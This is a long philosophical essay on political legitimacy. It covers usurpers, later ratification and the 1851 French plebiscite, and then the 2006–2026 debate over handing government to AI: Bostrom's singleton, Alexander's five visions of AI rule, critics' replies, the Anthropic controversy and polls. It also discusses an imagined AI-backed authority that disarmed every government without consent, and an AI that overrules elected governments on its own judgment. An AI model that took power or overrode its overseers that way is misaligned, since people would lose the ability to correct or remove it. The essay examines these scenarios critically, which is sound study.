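An instrumentalist may doubt that a voter whose party always loses has contributed much more to the railway than the usurper's subject has. Applbaum's best answer is that the voter had the same share in the decision as everybody else. His argument then depends heavily on the value of equal shares, so he faces the same question Kolodny did about how much they matter. His theory also allows more outside force than it first appears to. In "Forcing a People to Be Free" (2007), he argued that overthrowing a tyranny need not violate a people's collective freedom, because the tyrant's subjects may not yet be able to act as a people.

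### Which complaints a ruler could answer by reform

Some of these arguments count against how a ruler took power, which he can no longer change, while others count only against how he holds it now.

| Argument | What is wrong | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Pettit, domination | The people do not control the ruler | Elections, courts and rights of protest that the ruler cannot cancel |
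| Estlund, acceptability | The ruler claims power because he knows best | A way of making decisions that all qualified points of view could accept |
| Christiano and Kolodny, equality | The ruler stands above everyone else | Equal votes and officials who must answer to the voters |
| Applbaum, free agency | The people have no equal say in who governs | Free elections, with basic rights and a coherent government |
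| Stilz, self-determination | The people cannot see the government as their own | Willing support under free conditions, or separation |
| Ypi, Renzo, and Altman and Wellman, self-determination | The ruler imposed himself on a people entitled to decide for themselves | Nothing, as far as the takeover itself is concerned |

Stilz belongs with the critics of continuing rule, although her subject is conquest. She agrees with Hume that nearly every state owes something to conquest, and she thinks not all of those conquests need to be undone. American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Stilz thinks the case for restoring independence lapsed as government improved and Hawaiians came to support the union, and she cites the referendum in which more than 90 per cent of voters chose statehood. The vote is weaker evidence than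 it looks, because the ballot did not offer independence and native Hawaiians were by then a minority in the islands. Ypi also allows that time can end the injustice, but only once the laws reflect the will of the group that suffered it and the original imposition no longer affects their lives.

The arguments about acquisition also help explain Buchanan's rule against wrongly deposing a legitimate government. Stilz points out that Buchanan's concern for human rights doesn't support this rule, because the new government might protect those rights just as well. A people's right to keep the government it has made would support the rule.

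A usurper cannot answer Pettit's, Kolodny's or Applbaum's objections to his continuing rule just by governing better, because he could double incomes without giving his subjects any more control over him. To meet these objections, he would have to let his subjects dismiss him. If they then kept him in office in a free election, he would govern as their elected ruler. If Ypi and Renzo are right, his original seizure of power would still have been wrong, and he might owe an apology or compensation for it, but that would not be a reason to remove him.

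## Since 2005: whether later acceptance can make up for missing consent

Most usurpers claim that the people have accepted them on weaker evidence than a free election. They cite contented subjects, their years in power or a referendum they organized themselves. Aquinas allowed that subjects could recognize a ruler who had seized power by violence. More recent philosophers have asked what kind of acceptance could authorize such a ruler, and whether governing well helps him earn it.

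### Williams on justifying power to each subject

*In the Beginning Was the Deed*, a collection of political essays by the English philosopher Bernard Williams, appeared in 2005, two years after his death. Williams thought the "first political question" is how to secure order and safety, because people cannot pursue anything else together until they have answered it. Anyone who claims authority over people, and tells them they would be wrong to resist, must therefore offer each of them a justification. Williams called this the Basic Legitimation Demand. Sparta offered no justification to the helots, a people it had conquered and forced to work its land. It ruled them by terror, which Williams thought was closer to war than to politics.

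Williams's basic legitimation demand does not specify how a ruler must take power. A usurper who ends a civil war has a good answer to the first political question, since nearly everyone can understand why peace matters. But victory alone does not justify anything. *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand* (Hall, 2015) defends Williams against critics who accuse him of relying on hidden moral claims, and quotes his remark that a legitimation cannot simply be an account of successful domination.

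Williams added that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the ruler's coercive power produced that acceptance. He had in mind propaganda, conditioning and drugs, but also subtler cases in which nobody intends to manipulate anyone. Read literally, this test would disqualify every successful usurper. If the militia captain's patrols stop the killing in the besieged city, and the neighbours accept him because it has stopped, his coercion has indirectly produced their acceptance.

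In *Legitimacy beyond Consent*, Levitov (2010) reads the test more narrowly, as excluding beliefs that people hold only because of coercion and would reject as manipulative if they thought through how they came to hold them. Neighbours who can count the dead each morning would still believe that the streets were safer after thinking this through. But suppose the captain also owns the only printing press and prints false reports of massacres in the next town. Neighbours who accept him because of those reports would change their minds if they learned who had invented them. Acceptance based on good results can therefore pass the test, as long as people can check the results for themselves.

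Schools are a harder case because modern states compel children to attend lessons, some of which teach that the country's institutions are good. The philosopher Tamsin Shaw doubts that a secular state can win wide acceptance without manufacturing some of it. Levitov suggests that Williams saw his test as an ideal that states can meet to different degrees. On that reading, most democracies would fall short, but by much less than a usurper who had run every school and newspaper for twenty years.

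Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that the test does not fit the rest of Williams's theory. Williams wanted to derive political standards from what is inherent in politics, especially the difference between ruling people and dominating them. But the test sets a standard for how people should form beliefs, and that standard seems to need some other basis.

### Levitov on honest and intelligible reasons

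Levitov finds a similar gap in the Basic Legitimation Demand itself. Apartheid and caste states have justified themselves to favoured groups and intimidated everyone else, so a ruler can evidently keep order without justifying himself to every subject. Levitov therefore bases the demand on the moral premise that people can step back from their place in society and judge it, and that rulers should respect this ability.

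From this premise Levitov derives two conditions. The justification must be sincere, meaning that the rulers believe it themselves and have not used their power to implant the beliefs it appeals to. Williams had criticized the idea of an elite that secretly runs society on utilitarian principles while teaching everyone else a different morality. Such an elite might make people happier, but it would fail Levitov's condition because it hides its real reasons for ruling.

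Levitov also requires the justification to be intelligible, meaning that it must appeal in good faith to some of what each subject values. Understanding the words isn't enough, since anyone can understand the claim that Zeus commands obedience. But subjects don't all have to accept the justification, because no state could satisfy every anarchist and bandit.

Good results help a usurper to meet both conditions. Almost everyone values peace, so he can honestly offer it as a reason for his rule. But he could meet them without persuading anybody, so meeting them is very different from gaining consent. Levitov uses "legitimacy" for a right to give orders backed by force, and does not argue for a general duty to obey. Levitov also suggests that a state might need open debate or elected representatives to find out whether its justifications are adequate, and many usurpers would allow neither.

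### Song on affirming a state

Song argues in *Legitimacy as Affirmation* that approval can authorize a state even if nobody has consented to it. The argument uses the political scientist David Easton's distinction between specific support, which is approval of what the government delivers, such as a tax cut, and diffuse support, which is approval of the political system itself and can survive policies a person dislikes. In Song's sense, a citizen affirms her state if she supports the system because she thinks it is right. Since ruling is what states do, she cannot consistently affirm the state and deny that it may rule her. Supporting a charity is different, because charities do not by their nature command anyone.

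Affirmation can come long after a change of ruler. Song considers people whose country a stronger neighbour has annexed, and concludes that the neighbour's power over them would be legitimate if they came to affirm it. A usurper could gain legitimacy in the same way, but good results alone would not be enough. A subject who says only that he has made her rich has expressed specific support. To affirm his power, she would also have to think it right that the country has a system in which he rules.

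Under Song's theory, people may withdraw their affirmation of a ruler whenever they like, and their duty to obey ends when they do. If nine-tenths of the people affirm a ruler, he still has no right to rule the other tenth. Affirmation is void if the state obtained it by deceit, coercion, manipulation or inducements. Song uses this rule to answer Simmons, who objected that a state could otherwise make itself legitimate by indoctrinating people. Consent theorists already exclude consent obtained by such methods, so Song thinks a theory of affirmation can exclude affirmation obtained the same way.

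The ban on inducements is a problem for a ruler who relies on prosperity to win acceptance. Paying every household that signs a loyalty pledge is clearly an inducement, but a growing economy probably isn't, as long as the ruler's critics share in it.

The argument is weakest where it infers a right to rule from an attitude. If a woman thinks that monarchy is the best system and that her cousin would make the best king, her opinion does not make him king. Song would answer that this woman is only admiring a possible king, whereas a citizen affirms power that a state already exercises over her. That makes it inconsistent for the citizen to deny the state's authority, but she could remove the inconsistency by changing her mind, and it is unclear why she owes the state anything before she does. In practice, a ruler can also easily mistake silence for affirmation, because affirmation happens in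 people's heads.

### Subjects who have stopped wanting a choice

Even sincere approval may come from having no alternative. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that people unconsciously fit to what they can get, like those of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wishes should show that a social arrangement is just if the arrangement has limited what they wish for.

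Someone who has never been able to vote may come to think that voting is a waste of time, even if nobody has lied to her or frightened her. The list experiments that researchers use in autocracies would not detect this problem, because she is saying what she really thinks.

However, it would be dangerous to ignore what people say they want because they would want something else if they were free. A usurper could use the same argument to dismiss his critics, and anyone who claims to know people's real wishes is close to the paternal ruler Kant condemned. A better approach is to give people the missing option and see what they do. If a villager who could never leave gets the chance to live in the city and still prefers the village, her preference no longer depends on being stuck there. Similarly, if subjects have seen a rival campaign and could safely vote for him, keeping their ruler is much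 better evidence of acceptance than saying they are content.

### Waldron on injustices that circumstances overtake

Waldron argued in 1992 that an unjust act can create a situation that later stops being unjust, even if nobody forgives the act. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), he illustrates this with a dry plain where each group has its own waterhole. One group forces its way into another's waterhole and insists on sharing it, while keeping its own to itself. This is unjust and should stop. Then a drought dries up every waterhole nearby except the one they invaded. Everyone around it now needs its water to live, including the intruders' small children, so justice requires the owners to share it. Waldron says circumstances have superseded the injustice.

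Waldron developed the idea for New Zealand, where in the nineteenth century the British Crown acquired most of the South Island from the Ngai Tahu tribe for little more than £14,750. The population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, and the settlers' descendants have nowhere else to go. He stressed that changes in needs, resources and people's attachments matter, rather than the passage of time itself, and that these changes can also make an injustice worse.

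The obvious objection is that this view rewards whoever keeps what they seized the longest. Waldron replied that people should stop or reverse an unjust seizure at once, even if it might become just later. If anything, he argued, the prospect of a permanent loss makes the seizure worse for its victims. But once circumstances have changed, he would not try to deter future wrongdoers by denying people what justice now gives them, which he compared to hanging an innocent man to discourage criminals.

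This reply is convincing about thirsty children, but less so about a ruler, because a usurper can retire without anyone dying of thirst. The intruders also have a claim to a share of the water because of the drought, without their chief having a right to govern everyone who drinks it. Waldron wrote that people in this position should share resources "as though they were a new community", which suggests that they should also make a new decision about who governs. Recalling the old parliament twenty years after a coup might be absurd, but the usurper does not acquire the parliament's authority when its claim lapses.

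Waldron later applied his argument to sovereignty. He doubted that power should return to older authorities if they could not do what people now expect of a state. A usurper who had built good courts and hospitals could use this reasoning to keep power only if nobody else could run them.

Waldron also gave weight to the attachments people form over time. He quoted Hume's remark that custom "makes us prefer" what we already have "to other objects, which may be more valuable". Hume was writing about possessions, but people can grow attached to a ruler in the same way, and Elster's question about adaptive preferences then applies to that attachment.

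In *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, Patton argues that Waldron showed only that supersession is possible in limited circumstances, and doubts that colonized Australia meets them. Even where supersession occurs, it may not end every claim. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* distinguishes getting back what someone took from receiving reparation for the wrong of taking it. Changed circumstances can end the first claim without ending the second. Waldron has since accepted that compensation for the original wrong can remain due. A usurper's subjects might therefore lose any claim to have their old government back but still have a claim against him for destroying it.

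### What a valid ratification would need

These theories differ on what makes rule legitimate, but their arguments suggest four conditions that a people's later approval must meet to authorize a usurper.

1. People have information that the ruler does not control. Otherwise he can produce their approval himself, which Williams's test forbids. They need to know about the takeover as well as the achievements since.
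2. They have a real alternative. Voters must know who would govern if they rejected him, and be able to live with the answer. Without this, their approval may be an adaptive preference, or resignation like that of Hume's passenger, who could leave the ship only by drowning.
3. They are free to organize against him. Otherwise a small faction can dominate them, as Hume observed.
4. Their vote can remove him, and they can vote again later. If he would stay whatever the result, the vote decides nothing. Song's point that people can withdraw their affirmation is a reason to repeat the vote.

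Good results cannot replace any of these conditions, but they give people a good reason to vote for the ruler once the conditions hold. They can also make a fair vote harder to hold. A ruler who has governed alone for twenty years employs nearly everyone with experience in government, so his opponents will look inexperienced even if he never harasses them.

### The French plebiscite of December 1851

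Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon I, won the French presidency in 1848 with about three-quarters of the vote. The constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, and the Assembly would not change it. On 2 December 1851 he illegally dismissed the Assembly and used the army to crush resistance. Macmillan's *France's Second Republic* recounts that he then asked the French people to legalize what he had done. On 20 and 21 December, men over 21 voted on whether to maintain his authority and let him draw up a new constitution.

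The official count was 7,481,231 in favour and 647,292 against, or 92 per cent approval. Turnout was almost 82 per cent, so about three-quarters of all registered voters said yes.

The vote fell well short of the four conditions. Louis-Napoleon had shut down opposition newspapers and put about a third of the country under martial law. His leading opponents were in prison or exile, and the authorities arrested or prosecuted nearly 27,000 people after the coup. The ballot was secret for civilians but not for soldiers. Officials printed only "yes" ballots, so anyone who wanted to vote no had to bring his own. Voters had an alternative on paper, because Louis-Napoleon had promised to summon a new assembly and give up his mandate if he lost. But he commanded the army, and voters had just seen him break the constitution he had sworn to uphold.

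Louis-Napoleon might still have won a fair vote. If the count was accurate, about 3.4 million of his supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat him, and he had already won easily in 1848, when he did not control the government. The plebiscite is therefore some evidence that he was popular. But if he claims authority because people would have chosen him freely, he is relying on hypothetical consent after preventing them from giving actual consent.

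Later plebiscites show how much the conditions of a vote matter. In November 1852, 97 per cent of voters approved making Louis-Napoleon emperor, and 253,145 voted against. In 1868 he relaxed the controls on newspapers and public meetings. When he held another plebiscite in May 1870, six times as many people voted against, though 83 per cent still voted yes. Even then voters had no real alternative, because the question asked them to approve his liberal reforms, and a republican could not support the reforms without also supporting the emperor. That September the Prussians captured him in battle, and within two days crowds in Paris had helped to bring down the empire.

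### Whether approval can reach back

After his victory in 1851, Louis-Napoleon announced that more than seven million votes had absolved him of the coup. But the ballot had asked whether he should keep his authority, and a people can give a ruler authority from now on without agreeing that he had it before.

Private law sometimes lets later approval authorize an earlier act. If an agent buys a house on behalf of a client who never authorized the purchase, and the client then learns the facts and approves, English law generally treats the client as bound from the day the agent signed. A usurper who claimed to act for the people might argue that their approval in a fair vote likewise authorizes his earlier rule.

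Later acceptance can authorize a purchase more easily than it can authorize coercion. Suppose a surgeon saves a woman's life with an operation she had refused. She may be grateful, forgive him and decide not to sue, but none of this means he had her permission when he operated.

Retroactive authority would also have strange effects on the subjects. Suppose the captain's neighbours hold a fair vote twenty years after he declared the curfew, and choose to keep him. If their approval applied retroactively, it might turn the baker's walk across his yard in the first year into a breach of a duty he could not have known about. Other voters also cannot waive the baker's complaint for him, or the complaints of people who have died since.

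A valid ratification should therefore take effect only from the day of the vote. The voters can still choose to keep the marriages, property titles and court judgments of the past twenty years in force, and they probably will want to, because people have built their lives around them. They may also grant the captain an amnesty, and his good record is a reason to be generous. But an amnesty from punishment need not cancel what he owes to the people he harmed. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) argues that redress for historical injustices is possible even where the demands of justice have since changed. Someone the captain jailed in the first year for breaking the curfew could vote to keep him in office and still ask for compensation.

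## 2006 to 2026: proposals to let AI govern, and what the public has agreed to

A vote can remove a ruler only if he isn't strong enough to ignore it. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictator, or a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. The AI-backed authority is also a singleton, because it has disarmed every government.

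A singleton can end wars and arms races because it has no rivals. But if it governs badly, no outside power can intervene.

In a later paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn argued that everyone alive should share in the benefits of superintelligent AI, because everyone bears the risk. They also wanted to stop political influence from becoming far more concentrated than it is today. A singleton could meet the first aim much more easily than the second, which would require it to give up power it had seized. If AI made the world economy a thousand times as large, giving away 1 per cent of it would provide everyone with ten times today's average income.

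### Authorized handover and seizure

Handover is the transfer of governing decisions from people to AI systems, and a government can authorize it in small pieces. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. Rama remained responsible for it, and voters could still dismiss him. Whoever leads in AI could also use it to take power without anyone's agreement, as the group behind the AI-backed authority did. The public argument of 2026 was mostly about voluntary handover.

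Dickens, who writes about AI risk, argues that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default. One reason to take this seriously is that rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. The leaders of the Moscow coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but their troops never stormed the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. A ruler whose soldiers and tax collectors were machines would not have to worry about them refusing. He would also depend less on his subjects' work, so a general strike would be a weaker threat. Even an elected government with such machines might eventually be able to ignore the voters.

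How easily the leader in AI could seize power depends partly on how fast AI improves. If the best systems become twice as capable every year, by some measure, a company six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals'. If they become twice as capable every month, its systems are 64 times as capable. But having better software doesn't necessarily give the company more weapons or factories. Rivals could also steal its models, and its government could take it over. So the argument shows how a small group might come to rule everyone else, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

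Power could also shift without a vote or a coup. If companies and ministries that let AI decide do better than those that don't, each will hand over a little more, without anyone deciding how much to hand over in total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organizations end up giving more of themselves to the technology, whatever their original goal. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance or politics any more. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, points out that people could then lose control without AI formally replacing any government. Elections would continue, but voters could hardly judge what ministers and their AI systems were doing.

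### Alexander's case for handover

The essayist Scott Alexander defended handing control to AI in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, Alexander separates two views that critics often confuse. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if human interests suffer. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects this view. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AI systems, which have the aims people intended, might serve those interests best if they were in control. Alexander finds this view plausible.

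Alexander treats the state as a service provider, so a better provider may replace it. People want safety and fair courts, and on this view they have no reason to insist that humans supply them. He offers five visions of what might replace human government, from the weakest to the strongest. The names of the first four refer to familiar political institutions:

1. **Kemalist AI.** The Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. It removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and later returned power to civilians. An AI in that position would leave ordinary politics alone until it judged that the constitution was in danger.
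2. **President Claude.** Claude is the AI model made by the company Anthropic. The name suggests an AI that does the job of a human head of government.
3. **Parliament of Angels.** A parliament has many members, so the name suggests that several AI systems would have to settle matters among themselves.
4. **Night Watchman.** Philosophers call a government a night-watchman state if it protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does nothing else. An AI watchman would have a narrow job but would need enough force to defeat anybody who challenged it.
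5. **God.** People would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

People could lose more control to an AI that does little than to one that does a lot. Voters can replace a president who makes decisions every day after a few years, but a night watchman might do almost nothing for decades and still be impossible to remove. The Kemalist AI is the weakest of the five, yet it would decide for itself when to overrule an elected government, as the Turkish generals did.

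The comparison with a service provider fits the weaker proposals better than the strongest one. A household whose new electricity company raises its prices can go back to the old one, but people who had asked an AI to arrange everything could go back only if the AI allowed it. Alexander's defenders can answer that a fully aligned AI would allow it, because it would care about what people wanted. People would then be free to change provider as long as the AI remained aligned, but they could not protect that freedom if the AI changed.

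Customers also choose for themselves, while one AI would govern everybody. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Alexander's condition that "we" should determine to our own satisfaction that the AI is aligned, and asks how anyone could determine that. Even if someone could, "we" might mean all of humanity or thirty engineers who had run the tests. The engineers may be the only people able to understand the results, but their expertise does not make them everyone else's representatives.

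Alexander's proposal looks stronger when compared with the likely alternatives than with present-day democracy. Once a superintelligence exists, somebody has to tell it what to do. If that person is a company's chief executive or a president, he may become a singleton with the usual human vices. An aligned AI that made its own decisions might be a safer ruler than one that obeyed a bad person. This argument assumes that people will build a superintelligence and that they cannot build one that answers to many of them at once.

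### Consent and inevitability

In a reply published in November 2026, the scientist and writer Teslo objects mainly that she cannot see what role the consent of most of humanity would have in a handover to AI, or what democracy would mean afterwards. She has in mind the optimistic scenario, in which people live comfortably but no longer decide where their civilization is going. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of such a handover.

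She estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the big AI companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies. These figures are her impression from conversations, and they include both people who want a handover and people who only expect one. An employee at one of the companies told her that he would not choose rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but that he thought it was better than everyone dying and could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived.

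Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will sideline humans the "silent consensus". He attacked it in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 and published the lecture the next month as *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it good. If he is right, their agreement does very little to authorize rule by AI. It resembles that of Hume's passenger, who wakes up on a ship and accepts the captain because he cannot leave.

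Ball's evidence against inevitability comes from the labour market. He argued that someone who had learned five or ten years earlier what AI could do in 2026 would have predicted far more unemployment than there was. This shows that such forecasts can be too early, but they could still come true, as Ball admitted. If companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by people, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to go.

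### Keeping people in control

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should give people as much power as possible over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. Castro reports that earlier that month Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

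A limit on AI capability addresses a weakness in promises of human control. A minister who signs whatever an adviser gives him has only formal control, and the further the adviser's understanding exceeds his own, the less he can judge what he is signing. But a limit helps only if every company capable of exceeding it keeps to it. OpenAI also competes with the company it was implicitly criticizing, and it sells systems that do more and more work without supervision.

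Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, proposes using trusted AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep dangerous ones from getting ahead. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, praises the post but says that even this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids handover without being at least as bad. He thinks most AI companies know that handover is unwanted but have no better plan. Alexander's argument assumes that a superintelligence already exists, so people who reject handover might do better to oppose building one than to argue over who should command it. However, somebody would have to stop every company and government from building one, perhaps for ever. If a treaty were not enough, the enforcer might need some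 of the powers of Bostrom's singleton.

Another reply to Alexander concerns what people would become. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, discusses Alexander's godlike AI alongside much smaller cases of people handing work to AI, such as a speaker whose slides Claude had obviously written. A friend of Zhou's prompted Claude to improve a computer-assisted run through a Pokémon game he had never run himself, and had a world record within a couple of days. Mill had worried that a good despot would leave people mentally passive because their thinking could have no effect, whereas Zhou's friend gave up the effort willingly.

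### The quarrel over Anthropic

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Madison Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) describes a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. She reports an instrumentalist argument that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

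Supporters of this view compare government to driving, arguing that if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, and the evidence of its safety comes from a very large number of separate journeys. A permanent handover of government would happen only once, so nobody could measure its failure rate over many cases. People would also disagree about what counted as a failure.

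Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on principles derived from human values. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it had full corporate approval.

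Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he said people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for the sake of efficiency or security. Castro reports that Amodei compared the matter to old arguments about autocracy and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. On this point Amodei sides with the procedural view, since he denies that a more efficient ruler could make up for the loss of self-government.

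The evidence about Anthropic is mixed. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and some of the criticism came from commercial rivals a week after the company's shares began trading. Axios stood by the story. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks, although according to Castro it did cite essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches what Amodei has consistently said in public. Connor Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements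 by other leaders of the company. Parekh lists Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown among those who expect a "handoff". Amodei's denial does not show that Mills was wrong about the company's employees, who can hold views he rejects.

Amodei's defence depends on distinguishing governing from doing tasks. He opposes handing over government, but thinks it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from beginning to end. These examples are easy because a person or an elected government can decide whether to use the car or the drug. The economy in his 2024 essay is a harder case. Deciding who receives what is much of what governments do, and Bostrom counted taxation among the powers of a singleton. An AI that set everyone's income would be making a governing decision, even if we called it a task. But a parliament that could reject the AI's figures would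 still be governing, at least if its members understood them.

Amodei complained in turn that his rivals repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. The complaint is partly fair, because every company in the dispute is building systems that do longer tasks with less supervision. In their statements, neither Amodei nor his rivals specify which decisions an AI must never make.

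### What people tell pollsters

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the results:

| Subject of the question | Response |
|---|---|
| Who makes major decisions | 68% want humans to make all of them |
| A future run by AI | 67% view it negatively |
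| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| A button that would stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% want none to exist |

With a sample of that size, chance would rarely move a figure by more than about two points, so it does not explain the majorities. The wording makes more difference, as opposition to AI rule is nine points lower when people are asked about living in a world run by a superintelligence than when they are asked about humans making every major decision. Some people evidently want humans to make every major decision but would not refuse to live in a world where they didn't. Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the world's population.

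Earlier surveys were less consistent. In 2019 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain found that a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 it asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about giving some national parliamentarians' seats to an AI with access to the respondents' data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour, as were 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, while 60 per cent of Americans were against.

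European opinion may have changed in two years, but the second question also proposed having fewer politicians, which many people would have welcomed no matter what replaced them. The proposal still left some human members in parliament. The survey averaged about 250 people per country, too few to say much about any single country, and it took place before most people had talked to a capable AI system. It cannot show that Europeans would accept Alexander's godlike AI, or even his President Claude.

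Answering a poll does not authorize anything. The respondents were not making a decision, and the rest of the public took no part. A poll that found 90 per cent in favour of AI rule would be evidence that people saw it as legitimate, or of how they might vote. Given the actual results, an AI company could not plausibly claim that Americans have already accepted rule by AI, or that they would obviously agree to it if asked. Opinion could still change, because people often come to like a technology they once feared, and they might also come to like a ruler that controlled most of what they read.

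### Landemore's citizens' assembly

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would consider how fast AI should advance, but people could use the same method to consider whether AI should govern.

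Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang begin with the difficulty of slowing down together. They compare it to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt, in which the hunters share a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. If a share of the stag is worth 10 to each hunter and a hare is worth 4, a hunter should stay if he thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that everyone else will. With nine companions who are each 90 per cent likely to stay, the chance that all nine do is only 39 per cent, so he goes after the hare. He stays if each is 95 per cent likely to, because the chance is then 63 per cent.

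The companies and countries in the AI race may need assurance more than a world government to coerce them. Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators can see inside the companies, but the companies bring them in and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. An independent assembly might be more credible.

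Citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lottery. If 60 per cent of a population opposes a policy, a random assembly of 100 people has less than a 2 per cent chance of starting with a majority in favour. A worldwide assembly of 1,000 would include about 40 Americans and nearly 180 Indians, a very different mix from the people who now make decisions about advanced AI.

The members then hear evidence and argue, and many change their minds. This is the advantage of an assembly over a poll, but it also means their final vote no longer shows what the public thinks. It is better evidence of what the public would think after similar study. That makes it a carefully researched form of hypothetical consent, but the billions of people the lottery did not choose have not actually consented.

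Ireland dealt with this problem by adding a referendum. In 2016 its parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge, which recommended replacing the constitutional ban on abortion. The recommendation had no legal force of its own, but the government put a change to the voters, who approved it by 66 per cent to 34 in May 2018. A global assembly would have no parliament to set it up and no worldwide electorate to confirm its advice. If an AI company convened it, the company would be in the position of the window washer who proposed a date to the board. National parliaments could convene it together and put its advice to their own voters, but a country that voted no would then have a strong claim to stay out.

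A vote for a limited, reversible handover, such as letting an AI set bus timetables or draft a budget, would raise few new problems, because the next parliament could reverse it. A permanent handover would bind people not yet born. Locke denied that a father could promise obedience on his son's behalf, and a generation that voted unanimously for permanent rule by a godlike AI would be trying to make that promise for everyone's children.

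## The theories applied to an AI-backed authority that nobody authorized

A vote for permanent rule by AI would give at least some people a say, but the founders of the AI-backed authority consulted nobody before they disarmed every government, almost without bloodshed. The authority has since presided over twenty years of peace, personal freedom and a doubling of incomes, and nobody can remove it from power.

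The authority's right to rule, if it has one, would consist of permission to use force, a claim to be left in place, and the power to create duties by giving orders. Suppose it has ordered everyone to hand in their guns, and a farmer hides his grandfather's rifle, which no longer fires. The authority might be entitled to confiscate the rifle even if the farmer does nothing wrong by hiding it. Even then, it wouldn't follow that people must leave the authority in charge.

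### What each theory grants

| Theory | May it use force? | Must people leave it in place? | Must they obey because it commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent (Locke, Simmons) | Only as anyone may, for example to stop a murder | No | No |
| Fair play | Perhaps, to collect a fair share of the cost of peace | No | No, though they may owe one another a share |
| Raz | Probably, where it has authority | Not if they could safely install a better ruler | On some subjects, if they do better by obeying |
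| Instrumentalism | Yes, if no available alternative would do better | Only while replacing it would do more harm than good | Not on Brinkmann's version |
| Domination | No general permission | No | No |
| Acceptability | Only in an emergency | No | Only in an emergency |
| Equality | No general permission | No | No |
| Self-determination | No general permission | No | No |

Hobbes would have answered yes to all three questions, because he held that people who live openly under an authority's protection have submitted to it. Anyone who wants a consent requirement to rule out some rulers has to answer as Locke and Simmons do.

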